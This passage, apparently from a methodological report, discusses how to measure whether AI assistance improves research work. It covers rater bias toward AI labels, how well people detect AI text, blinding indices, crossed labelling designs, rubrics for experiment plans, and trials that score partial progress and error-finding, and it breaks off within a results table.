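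Other experiments have found anything from a clear penalty to none. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, and several attempts to reduce the penalty failed. But in *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories with a human label, an AI label or no author line, and found no reliable difference in ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. A short review in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found mixed results in earlier experiments, and suggests that differences between the groups of volunteers may partly explain them.

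*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) varied both the label and the true source of advice, so some of the 500 participants read AI advice labelled as human, or the reverse. The AI label lowered quality ratings from 3.91 to 3.60, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Whatever the label, participants rated the AI's advice higher than the human advice, at 4.05 against 3.46. If the two effects add, a study with truthful labels would have found the AI only about 0.28 points ahead (0.59 − 0.31), less than half its real lead.

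Evidence on academic writing is thinner. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke that used excerpts in the style of German theses. Evaluators systematically preferred texts labelled as human-written, even when the label was false.

Raters can also trust a text more when they know that AI was involved. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, asked 69 people with a background in machine learning to rate abstracts of research papers. Each abstract was the human original, an AI-edited version, or one that an AI had written from the rest of the paper. Some participants were told which was which, and the others had to guess. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust in the AI-edited abstracts was 0.83 among those who knew and 0.28 among those who guessed. Trust in the human abstracts was also higher among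 those who knew (0.78 against 0.38), while trust in the fully AI-written ones hardly differed.

Participants then saw all three versions of each abstract and chose a favourite. Those who knew the sources chose the AI-edited version 55% of the time, while those who didn't know showed no clear preference. The study was small and the AI was Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly weak model from 2024. Still, its participants seem to have viewed AI editing favourably.

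AI reviewers may also treat AI assistance and AI authorship differently. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), they rated identical papers lower on average with a statement that AI had done all the work, but not significantly lower with a disclosure of AI assistance.

No single figure fits all of these results, and none of the experiments asked scientists to rate identical research proposals with different labels. The 0.50-point deduction in the worked example is probably too high for AI-assisted work. If the deduction were the 0.31 points found for advice, and raters made the same guesses, the bias would be about −0.12. But a study can't assume that the effect on ratings is small, or even that it is negative.

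### Can experts tell?

The bias also depends on how often raters guess correctly. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 and found that people generally did little better than chance. Twenty experienced surgeons were right 54% of the time when judging whether a person or an AI had written full-length manuscripts. Average accuracy was 58% across studies of texts used to judge an author's competence, such as essays, manuscripts and application statements.

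Some raters are far better than others at recognising AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read nonfiction articles, half of them written by AI models from 2024. Four people who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, performed close to chance. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. These users recognised overused words, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

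Readers can sometimes tell which research texts AI wrote, too. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one reader judged whether 120 introductions to research articles were written by a human or by AI, and was right about 108. Anthropic's Claude had written half of the 120. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026), four senior physicists and astronomers judged 32 one-page research plans, 24 of them written by AI models from mid-2025. The reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, although individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

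The overall percentage of correct guesses matters less than the difference in how often raters suspect AI:

| Raters | Texts | AI texts judged to be AI | Human texts judged to be AI | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five frequent AI users (Russell and colleagues) | Nonfiction articles | 93% | 4% | 89 |
| Four people with little experience of AI writing (Russell and colleagues) | Nonfiction articles | 57% | 52% | 5 |
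| One reader (*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*) | Article introductions | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Four physicists and astronomers (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues) | Research plans | 79% | 28% | 51 |
| 63 university lecturers (Ramos) | Thesis excerpts | 57% | 36% | 21 |

Experience with AI writing seems to matter more for recognizing it than knowledge of the subject. That could be a problem for studies of AI research, where most suitable raters use language models every day. However, the machine-learning readers studied by Akpinar and colleagues had all used language models and still identified the source of an abstract no better than chance. Abstracts are short and follow strict conventions, so they may contain fewer clues. In the study by Russell and colleagues, one frequent user's detection rate fell from about 90% to 17% when the articles came from a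 newer reasoning model.

These studies mostly tested AI-generated text, but raters in an uplift study need to judge AI-assisted work. The AI's contribution may be hard to notice among a person's own phrases and choices. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026), professionals wrote descriptions of research figures with and without AI. Readers mistook the AI-assisted descriptions for purely human work 45% of the time and attributed 42% of the human descriptions to AI alone.

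The readers in *LLM or Human?* suspected AI in just over half of the abstracts, but often in the wrong ones. They thought AI had been involved in 22 of 33 AI-edited abstracts and 18 of 32 human ones, a difference of about 10 percentage points. They suspected it in only 13 of the 33 abstracts that AI had written entirely. When readers guess this poorly, even a large penalty for suspected AI use would cause little bias against AI-assisted work. Longer documents could contain more signs of AI use, and language models correctly guessed the condition of the student proposals discussed earlier up to 67% of the time.

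### What a correct guess shows

Raters can guess well which work used AI and still score it without bias, because better work may itself reveal the condition. Suppose every proposal is either good, with a score of 4, or weak, with a score of 3. If 35% are good without AI and 65% are good with it, the average scores are 3.35 and 3.65, so the true uplift is 0.30. Raters who score every proposal accurately, but assume that the good ones used AI and the weak ones did not, will guess correctly for 65% of the proposals in each condition.

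Experimenters might try to correct for those guesses by comparing the two conditions only among proposals that raters guessed the same way. In both conditions, every proposal that raters attributed to AI scored 4 and every other proposal scored 3. The difference between conditions is therefore zero within each group, and so is the "corrected" uplift. The correction has removed a real benefit, because the guess was just another measure of quality. Adding the guess to a regression as a control variable causes the same problem.

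Real guesses depend on quality less perfectly, so the correction would usually remove only part of the uplift. Experimenters wouldn't know how much, though.

Raters can also make the opposite assumption, that good work must be human. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), readers found the AI text in a pair more readable about 70% of the time, but tended to assume that a person had written whichever text they found more readable. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports a similar pattern in responses to art. Raters who assume this recognise AI mainly in bad work, so the texts they attribute to AI will have lower scores. This will look like a penalty for using AI even if they never deduct points for it.

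One experiment in *Beauty Is Human* had 230 people rate poems before asking them who had written each one, so the question about a poem couldn't influence that poem's rating. People may still have guessed who wrote a poem before rating it, because the consent form had said that the study concerned authorship.

The physics study shows how hard such results are to interpret. Reviewers called a plan AI-written when it looked "too clean", lacked citations or followed a tidy five-step template, but they also pointed to unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods, which are faults in any plan. They gave the AI plans an average of 3.51 out of 5 and the human plans 3.52. The plans may have been equally good and suspicion may not have affected the scores, or the AI plans may have been better but lost their lead because reviewers marked down work they suspected was AI-written. If reviewers deducted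 0.50 points from each plan they suspected, the 51-percentage-point difference in suspicion between AI and human plans would have hidden an AI advantage of about 0.26 points.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had the reviewers guess each plan's origin before scoring it, which may have strengthened any label effect. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, correctly identified the origin of all 32 plans and scored the AI plans about 0.9 points higher than the human ones. A rater who recognises AI work may therefore favour it, because of the label, the style or the quality of the plans.

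### Hiding the condition

The easiest precaution is not to tell raters that the study is about AI. In a small experiment that Ramos reviewed, participants had text conversations with either a person or a chatbot. Those who knew in advance that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know.

Raters are less likely to work out a study's purpose if each sees only one piece of work. Cheong and colleagues switched to this design after pilot participants who read several articles realised that the study was measuring bias. The new design needed about 2,000 people. That is feasible for a news article but not for research proposals, which need expert raters. A study with 470 ratings in each of two conditions would need 940 experts if each rated one proposal, or 235 if each rated four.

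Experimenters can also remove clues from the work by setting a word limit, requiring one template, standardising fonts and citation formats, and deleting stray remarks from a chatbot. This mostly takes staff time, but it doesn't reliably hide which work used AI. The physics study used a one-page template and uniform formatting, and had ChatGPT correct the spelling and grammar of the human plans, but the reviewers still guessed well. Paraphrasing didn't fool the frequent AI users in the study by Russell and colleagues either.

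Some features that suggest AI use also affect the quality of the work. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing compare human and AI passages without knowing their source. The readers strongly preferred the human prose when the AI models (from 2024) had received only instructions and examples. After the models received further training on a particular author's books, the readers preferred the AI passage for quality about 58% of the time.

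That training also cut the share of AI passages that detection software recognised from 97% to 3%. Readers may have stopped penalising the AI style, or the passages may have improved. A cliché is both a clue to AI authorship and a fault in the writing, so removing it makes the AI authorship harder to recognise and also improves the passage.

A more thorough remedy is to rewrite everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did with a language model in their 2024 study of research ideas. Suppose AI raises a proposal's score by 0.20 points through better content and 0.10 through clearer explanation. If the rewriting makes every proposal equally clear, the measured uplift will be 0.20. That is correct for a study of ideas but too low for a study of whole proposals, and the method would be useless for measuring help with writing.

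The rewriting model may also improve the content. It might add a missing step to a vague experiment plan, which would help whichever condition had more vague plans. To catch such changes, someone has to compare each rewritten proposal with the original, ideally its author.

A sensible test of the method is to have one set of raters score a random sample of proposals in their original form and a different set score the same proposals after rewriting. If the gap between conditions shrinks after rewriting, some of it came from presentation or the label effect, though the comparison can't separate the two.

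If the same model rewrites every proposal, the text doesn't need to look human. Raters may suspect AI in all of the proposals, but an equal deduction from both conditions doesn't change the difference between them. For the same reason, experimenters should apply any AI correction to both conditions, not just to the human work.

### Asking raters for their guesses

Whatever precautions a study takes, researchers can ask raters which works they thought involved AI. This adds a minute or two per rater. The best time to ask is after raters have submitted all their scores, because the question reveals the study's purpose. The form should also ask how sure they are and what made them think so.

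Medical researchers have long faced this problem, since patients who know they are getting the real drug may report feeling better. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* notes that many trials don't check whether blinding worked. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025) compare three ways to score blinding from people's guesses about who got which treatment, in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*.

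The Bang index measures how well people guess within one condition:

Bang index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

"Don't know" answers count in the total but in neither share. If raters attribute 50 of 100 AI-assisted proposals to AI and 20 to people working alone, and answer "don't know" for the other 30, the index is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. It ranges from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right, and is 0 when right and wrong guesses balance. In the worked example with 70% correct guesses, it is 0.40 in both conditions. Trialists often treat values between −0.2 and 0.2 as successful blinding, or between −0.3 and 0.3 by a looser standard, but these cut-offs are only conventions.

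The James index gives one figure for the whole study, from 0 (no blinding) to 1 (perfect blinding). It compares the pattern of guesses with what chance would produce and gives the most weight to "don't know" answers, on the assumption that they are the best sign that blinding worked. In the worked example the index is 0.30, below the usual cut-off of 0.5. It works poorly in studies that don't let raters answer "don't know".

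The Simple index is the share of raters who guess AI in the AI condition minus the share who guess AI in the other condition, or 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 in the worked example. It is the most convenient index for estimating bias because the same difference appears in the bias formula. It requires every rater to choose, so those who don't know have to guess or be left out of the calculation.

An acupuncture trial shows why a study needs to compare guesses across conditions. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, and 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also thought it was real. The Bang index for the real acupuncture group was 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding had failed completely. The Simple index, which compares the two groups' guesses, was only 0.1, so expectations could explain little of any difference between the groups. Similarly, if raters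 suspect AI in every proposal, their suspicion could explain little of any difference in ratings between proposals written with and without it.

Blinding can work well when AI and people produce a standard kind of document. In a 2023 trial, either an AI or a sonographer made the initial assessment of an ultrasound scan, and cardiologists then guessed which had made it. They guessed AI for 32% of the AI's assessments and 24% of the sonographers', and said they didn't know for 43% of each. Research proposals vary much more than these assessments, so they probably contain more clues about whether AI was used.

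An index measures only how well people guessed. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues point out that the bias caused by people's beliefs is still difficult to estimate. Estimating it also requires knowing the size of the label effect.

### Separating the label from the work

A crossed design varies true AI use and stated AI use separately, as the study of advice did. Experimenters randomly label half of the AI-assisted proposals as AI-assisted and half as unassisted, and do the same with the proposals written without AI. In the worked example, if an unassisted proposal with an honest label scores 3.00 on average, the results would be:

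| | Labelled "no AI" | Labelled "AI-assisted" |
|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| Written with AI | 3.30 | 2.80 |

Work done with AI scores 0.30 higher than work done without it in either column, which is the true uplift. The AI label lowers the score by 0.50 in either row. Researchers who used only truthful labels would compare 2.80 with 3.00 and conclude that AI made the work worse.

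The design needs no extra proposals, because different raters can see the same proposal with different labels. If the label effect is the same for work done with and without AI, the design also needs hardly any extra ratings, since every rating helps estimate both the uplift and the label effect. But raters might penalize AI use only in weak proposals, so the uplift could depend on the label. Detecting a difference in uplift between the two labels takes about four times as many ratings as detecting an uplift of the same size.

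A bigger drawback is that the experimenters have to deceive expert colleagues. They need ethical approval and have to explain the deception afterwards, which may make it harder to recruit the same people again. The deception can also fail, because a rater who recognises an AI's style won't believe a "no AI" label. The measured effect of the labels will then be too small.

Experimenters can avoid lying to raters by giving truthful labels to a random half of them and no labels to the rest, much as Akpinar and colleagues did. In the worked example, the measured uplift is −0.20 among raters with labels and 0.10 among raters without them. The labels increase the difference in belief from 40 to 100 percentage points, so 60 extra points change the uplift by −0.30. At that rate, a full 100 points would change it by −0.30/0.60 = −0.50, which is the label effect. Subtracting this effect from the result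 from raters with labels gives an uplift of −0.20 + 0.50 = 0.30.

This correction avoids the flaw in adjusting for individual guesses, because raters got labels at random. If the raters had no prejudice, both halves would report 0.30 and the correction would be zero. The method assumes that being told which work used AI has the same effect as being fairly sure, and dividing by 0.60 magnifies any random error. If raters guessed very accurately, the labels would add so little information that the estimate would be useless.

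### When people know how they did their own work

Even when raters are blind, a label can affect the people producing the work. Hazra and colleagues recruited 300 people, mostly with computer science training, to edit abstracts for a mock conference. Each abstract was either the published original or a version by GPT-4o, and some of the editors were told which. Reviewers then voted on the results without knowing the source.

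Editors changed an average of 248 characters in a human abstract when they knew that a person had written it, and 310 when they didn't. Reviewers accepted about 73% of the human abstracts in both cases. They accepted 70.6% of the AI abstracts when editors didn't know the source and 77.3% when editors did, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.081).

The AI versions were 2.4 points behind the human ones when editors didn't know the source and 3.7 points ahead when they did. Neither gap was statistically significant. People who use AI at work know they are using it, so the result for informed editors is closer to ordinary use. The extra care they take with an AI draft is part of the uplift, and a study shouldn't try to remove it.

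A researcher who scores her own proposal knows which tools she used, how much she likes them and how much effort the proposal took. She may rate an AI-assisted draft highly because it was easy to write, or poorly because it doesn't feel like hers. A blinding index can't help with self-ratings, because she would always guess correctly.

Her score may be a poor measure of quality even without AI. The professionals who wrote descriptions of research figures also rated their own work, and their ratings did not clearly match those from experts, with or without AI. For descriptions written without AI, higher confidence was associated with somewhat lower ratings from others (a correlation of −0.33).

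Experimenters have a similar conflict when they rate work for their own study. The four human reviewers in the physics study were among its authors, so they knew its purpose, though they couldn't see who had written each plan. Outside raters would have cost more but would have had less reason to look for signs of AI.

Some studies need self-ratings, perhaps because only the researcher knows whether a suggestion changed her thinking. These studies can compare two AI models and hide their names. The researcher will still know that she used AI, but that will be true in both conditions. If one model is much better, she may soon work out which one she has.

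## How can help with designing experiments be measured?

A plan for an experiment has no results yet, so it is hard to tell whether AI improved it. Evaluators can ask experts to rate the plan, compare it with a choice that later turned out better, or have people follow it and record how far they get. All three methods depend on a view of what a good design should achieve.

### A rubric for designs

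Take the earlier example of a researcher who wants to know why a language model gives worse medical answers in Spanish than in English. She suspects that the model knows less medicine in Spanish. Raters could score her plan from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

| Quality | Question for the rater | A plan that scores 1 | A plan that scores 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the question | Do the measurements bear on what she wants to know? | Measures how fluent the answers are | Measures how many answers are medically correct |
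| Controls for rivals | Would the results look different if another explanation were true? | Uses only translated questions, so clumsy translation could produce the same gap | Adds questions that doctors wrote in Spanish |
| Is feasible | Can she carry it out with her time, money and data? | Needs 5,000 graded answers by Friday | Needs 400 graded answers, with the graders already hired |
| Would change a belief | Could a likely result make her act differently? | She will blame the model whatever happens | A small gap would end the project |

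For the second and fourth qualities, raters can estimate how likely each result would be under each explanation. Suppose she thinks that weak medical knowledge and clumsy translation are equally likely explanations, and that only one is true. If she uses only translated questions, a gap is 90% likely under either explanation, so finding one leaves her estimate for each at 50%.

Now suppose she adds questions written in Spanish. Weak knowledge would still produce a gap on those questions 90% of the time, but clumsy translation would do so only 20% of the time, by chance. If she finds a gap, the probability that weak knowledge is the cause rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. The second design is better because either result would change her mind.

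Averaging the four scores can hide a fatal flaw. A brilliant plan that is too expensive for anyone to run might score 5, 5, 1 and 5, an average of 4.0. A decent plan that scores 4, 4, 3 and 4 averages only 3.75, even though it is the better one to run. Experimenters should report the scores separately or compare each plan's lowest score.

They should also give every participant the same budget. A chatbot can add ten more controls to a plan in seconds, and raters may be impressed by a thorough plan that would take a year to carry out.

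An automatic checklist costs less than expert raters but measures less. *Dr. Claw* used one to compare a coding agent working in its research workspace with the same agent working alone. The agent ran three medical data studies in each condition, and a program checked the output for 21 elements of good practice. The agent included 95% of them with the workspace and 87% without it, but the interval for the difference ran from zero to 14 percentage points.

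Both versions always compared several models and tested them properly on held-back data, so those checklist items could not distinguish the two versions. The difference in scores came from subgroup analyses, limitations sections and citations of real papers. The checklist recorded only whether each element was present, so an analysis of the wrong subgroups would have earned the same point as a good one.

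### Asking experts to rate the plan

METR has had its own researchers score new AI evaluations designed by AI models. The task was part of METR's latest evaluations of public models on skills relevant to AI research, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review.

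An evaluation is an experiment on a model, so designing one takes the same skills as designing other experiments. The raters were also qualified to judge the designs, because they run evaluations for a living. But "useful" is an all-or-nothing standard. A design that a researcher could repair in an hour would fail, as would one that misunderstands the problem, although another rater might call the repairable design borderline. Rating designs on a scale would show how close the models came to a useful design, and whether newer models come closer.

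A score of zero also doesn't rule out occasional successes. If raters find none of *n* designs useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a common rule of thumb, or about 10% for 30 designs. For comparison, it would help to know how often METR's own employees produce a useful design on their first attempt. Raters could score human and AI designs together without knowing which is which.

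Even then, the exercise would measure AI-generated work. To measure uplift, METR could randomly give some of its researchers access to a model and have raters compare the evaluations each group designs.

The seven-person study in *Dr. Claw* came closer to that. It compared working with no AI, with general assistants such as ChatGPT, and with the Dr. Claw workspace. Blind raters scored each stage of the work on a 1-to-5 scale, using a separate rubric for each. For the experiment stage, they considered whether the setup was reasonable, the analysis correct and the interpretation good. For the publication stage, they considered structure, technical accuracy, readability and whether the paper gave enough information to reproduce the work.

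At the experiment stage, work done with Dr. Claw scored highest and work done without AI scored lowest. A test of all three conditions together found a significant difference (p = 0.003), but Dr. Claw's scores did not differ significantly from those of either other condition (p = 0.094 for both). With seven people, the lowest p-value the usual test can give is 0.016, or 0.047 after correcting for three comparisons. A comparison could therefore reach significance only if all seven people's scores differed in the same direction.

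The controls would have been weak even with a larger sample. Participants used Dr. Claw on set tasks after three weeks of practice, but for the other two conditions they reported on tasks from memory. Blind rating can't correct for differences between the tasks, or for any tendency to remember the ones that went badly.

The experiment score also combined design with analysis and interpretation, so a higher score needn't mean a better design. The recorded time for this stage left out the time models took to run. That is sensible for measuring people's effort, but a design that needed ten times as much computing would have looked just as fast.

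### Comparing the plan with a better choice

After a project ends, people can often see where it went wrong. Anthropic used this hindsight to test whether models choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers did. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track.

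Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. These are the shares of moments at which four of the models won:

| Model | Model's step judged better |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% |
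| Claude Mythos Preview | 64% |

With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The differences between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance, but the 13-point rise from the first to the last probably isn't.

Anthropic chose only moments when the researchers had done badly, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. Suppose a model and a researcher are equally good, and each takes a good step 70% of the time, independently of the other. The model would still do better than the researcher in 70% of the cases where she took a bad step, and in none of the cases where she took a good one.

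Real detours probably happen at harder moments than average, which would lower the model's share in the first set. A model could therefore score 64% whether it is worse than the researchers, equal to them or better. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like and uses it mainly to track models over time.

It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a share *d* of all decisions were detours and the rest were strong steps, the model's overall share of wins would be roughly:

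0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if 68% of decisions were detours. This calculation probably understates the model's ability, because proposing the same strong step as the researcher doesn't count as a win, and some of the remaining 80% may have been ties.

The judge's scores are also uncertain. The researcher's step had a known result, but nobody carried out the model's step, so the judge had to guess its result. The judge may have favoured suggestions that resembled what eventually worked, even if something else would have worked sooner. Hindsight can also be unfair to the researcher, because checking the most likely cause first is a good decision even when the cause turns out to be something else. The judge was also a Claude model scoring other Claude models, which may have raised their scores.

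Anthropic could test for these problems by having experts judge a sample of the moments, with only half of the experts shown how the session ended. If the experts who saw the ending favored the model much more often than the others did, part of its advantage would come from hindsight.

The test also doesn't measure uplift, because the researchers never saw the suggestions, and they were already using Claude when they took the detours. How much a suggestion helps depends on whether people recognise a good one. In the example with the 70% success rates, a researcher who always recognised the better of two steps would take a good one 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), even though the model is no better than she is. If she chose at random, she would stay at 70%. An uplift study could pick random moments in ongoing projects, show the model's suggestion to a random half of the researchers, and have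 raters compare the two groups' next steps.

### Following the plan

As the execution study showed, carrying out a plan can reveal faults that raters missed. Where a problem has a natural scale, the result can be a single number. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The floor was how well the weak supervisor would do by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap between them that the agents closed:

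share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring. But two people working a normal week spend about 80 hours, so the agents worked roughly ten times as long, and their score reflects persistence as well as good design. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

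Most projects have no such scale, and recording only success or failure may reveal very little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which the researchers chose to study security risks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025.

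The trial tested planning as well as manual skill. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. It would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate.

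On the core task that most people completed, the success rate was 69% with AI and 55% without it. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

### Scoring partial progress

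Hong and colleagues had also defined a milestone for each task before the trial, to give some credit to people who made progress without finishing. More people with AI than without it reached the milestone on every task but one. But most milestones came late in the task, so they didn't distinguish people who had got halfway from those who had barely started. Hong and colleagues therefore split four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got.

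An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose 100 people in each condition attempt a task with four steps:

| Progress | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least step 1 | 70 | 90 | 3.9 |
| At least step 2 | 40 | 70 | 3.5 |
| At least step 3 | 20 | 40 | 2.7 |
| All 4 steps | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

A study that counted only finished tasks would find no uplift. To calculate an odds ratio for a step, experimenters divide the number of people who reached it by the number who didn't, then divide the result for people with AI by the result for people without it. If 70 of 100 people with AI and 40 of 100 people without it reached step 2, the odds ratio is (70/30) / (40/60) = 3.5. An ordinal regression combines the steps into one estimate using only their order, so it doesn't assume that going from step 1 to step 2 is as much progress as going from step 3 to step 4.

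In the trial, the completion rate was higher for people with AI on 21 of the 22 steps. An ordinal regression gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The result on the 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few capable people in one condition can raise the completion rates for a whole series of steps.

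People may also reach an early step quickly with a poor plan. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials about as often as the others did. Counting requests would have suggested that AI helped with planning, but checking them against the correct list showed only that people started sooner. As in the invented example, AI can help people start without helping them finish, so a study should report completion as well as partial progress.

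*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial, which gave ten laboratory novices a three-day task and recorded their progress by the day. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed all three days. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

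Most of the people who failed did so on the second day. All five people with AI and four of the five without it passed the first day. On the second day, three of the five with AI passed, but only one of the four without it did. The four people left all passed the third day, but four is too few to tell much about how difficult that day was.

Experts gave hints to participants who were stuck so that everyone would get through as much of the task as possible. This produced more observations but probably also reduced the difference between the conditions. A study that allows hints could standardise them and use the number each person needs at each step as another measure of progress.

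Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy and recommended tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. But tasks can also be too hard. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, almost nobody completed the core tasks, with or without AI. If a task has steps of varying difficulty, researchers don't have to guess the right level in advance.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommended dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. A study of research work could do this by having raters score each participant's plan and then giving everyone the same data to analyse. Participants with poor plans would still be tested fairly on how well they interpret results.

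## How can help with interpreting results be measured?

If everyone in a study analyses the same data, the experimenters can choose data whose correct interpretation they already know. For example, if a model's medical answers score differently in English and Spanish because one language was graded more harshly, a researcher who attributes the difference to the model's medical knowledge is wrong, however well she argues. Studies of research ideas have no known correct answers, so they depend on raters' opinions or on months of further work.

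### Tests with a known answer

Experimenters can simulate data and build in the cause. For the Spanish example, they could generate scores for a model that knows medicine equally well in both languages, then deduct points from every Spanish answer that one grader marked. Participants get the scores, a list of who graded each answer, and an hour to name the most likely cause. The outcome measure is the share of participants in each condition who reach the correct conclusion. Some datasets should contain no gap, and some should contain too little information to identify a cause, or participants will learn that there is always something to find. Simulated data are tidier than real data because they contain only the problems the experimenters thought of.

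A more realistic test uses real analyses that contain errors. Experimenters can plant the errors or pick a published paper whose errors somebody has documented. They need to count false alarms as well as errors found. Suppose an analysis contains four errors. Without AI, a reader reports three problems, two of them real. With AI, she reports ten, three of them real. She has found 75% of the errors instead of 50%, but her false alarms have risen from one to seven. If each false alarm takes an hour to rule out, she spends six more hours on them to find one more error.

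Experimenters who plant errors know exactly how many there are, but may make them too easy or too obscure. Documented errors occurred naturally, but the list of them may be incomplete, so an apparent false alarm can be a real error that nobody had noticed. If the errors are public, the AI's training data may also include descriptions of them.

Another option is to ask people whether a published finding is real, without showing them the result of an existing replication (a repeat of the study with new data), and then compare their answers with that result. Replications are scarce. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a psychology project that took over five years to replicate 100 studies. Replications can also be wrong, since one with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in five.

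A reproduction takes less work because it only reruns the original analysis on the original data. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomized study in which five evaluators reproduced results from 20 papers, with and without an AI agent running GPT-5.4. The papers were chosen to include two from social science that earlier checkers had failed to reproduce perfectly, and the evaluators didn't know which papers had passed the earlier checks. But all five evaluators also co-wrote the study, so they knew what it was testing.

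Experimenters can also ask for forecasts, which don't need an answer key in advance. For example, if harsh marking of Spanish answers caused their lower scores, the gap should shrink when new graders mark the same answers in careful English translation. Participants estimate how likely the gap is to shrink, and then somebody runs the experiment. This works on real projects, and no AI can have memorised the result. But a forecast can be right for the wrong reason, so participants should also write down their explanation.

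The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A researcher who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the gap shrinks and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score reflects both calibration and how well people distinguish true conclusions from false ones. People are well calibrated if the conclusions they hold with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A study should therefore also report average confidence minus the share of correct conclusions, which shows whether people are overconfident.

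### Teams that checked published papers

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, used documented errors in a randomized trial. They assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT however they liked. The remaining "AI-led" teams couldn't read the paper, data or code themselves and had to do everything through ChatGPT.

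Each team had seven hours to check a social science paper. It had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). Every event included two papers with errors that the organisers had found earlier and kept private, so neither the teams nor ChatGPT could look them up. Errors counted as "major" if they could affect a paper's claims.

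| Outcome | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

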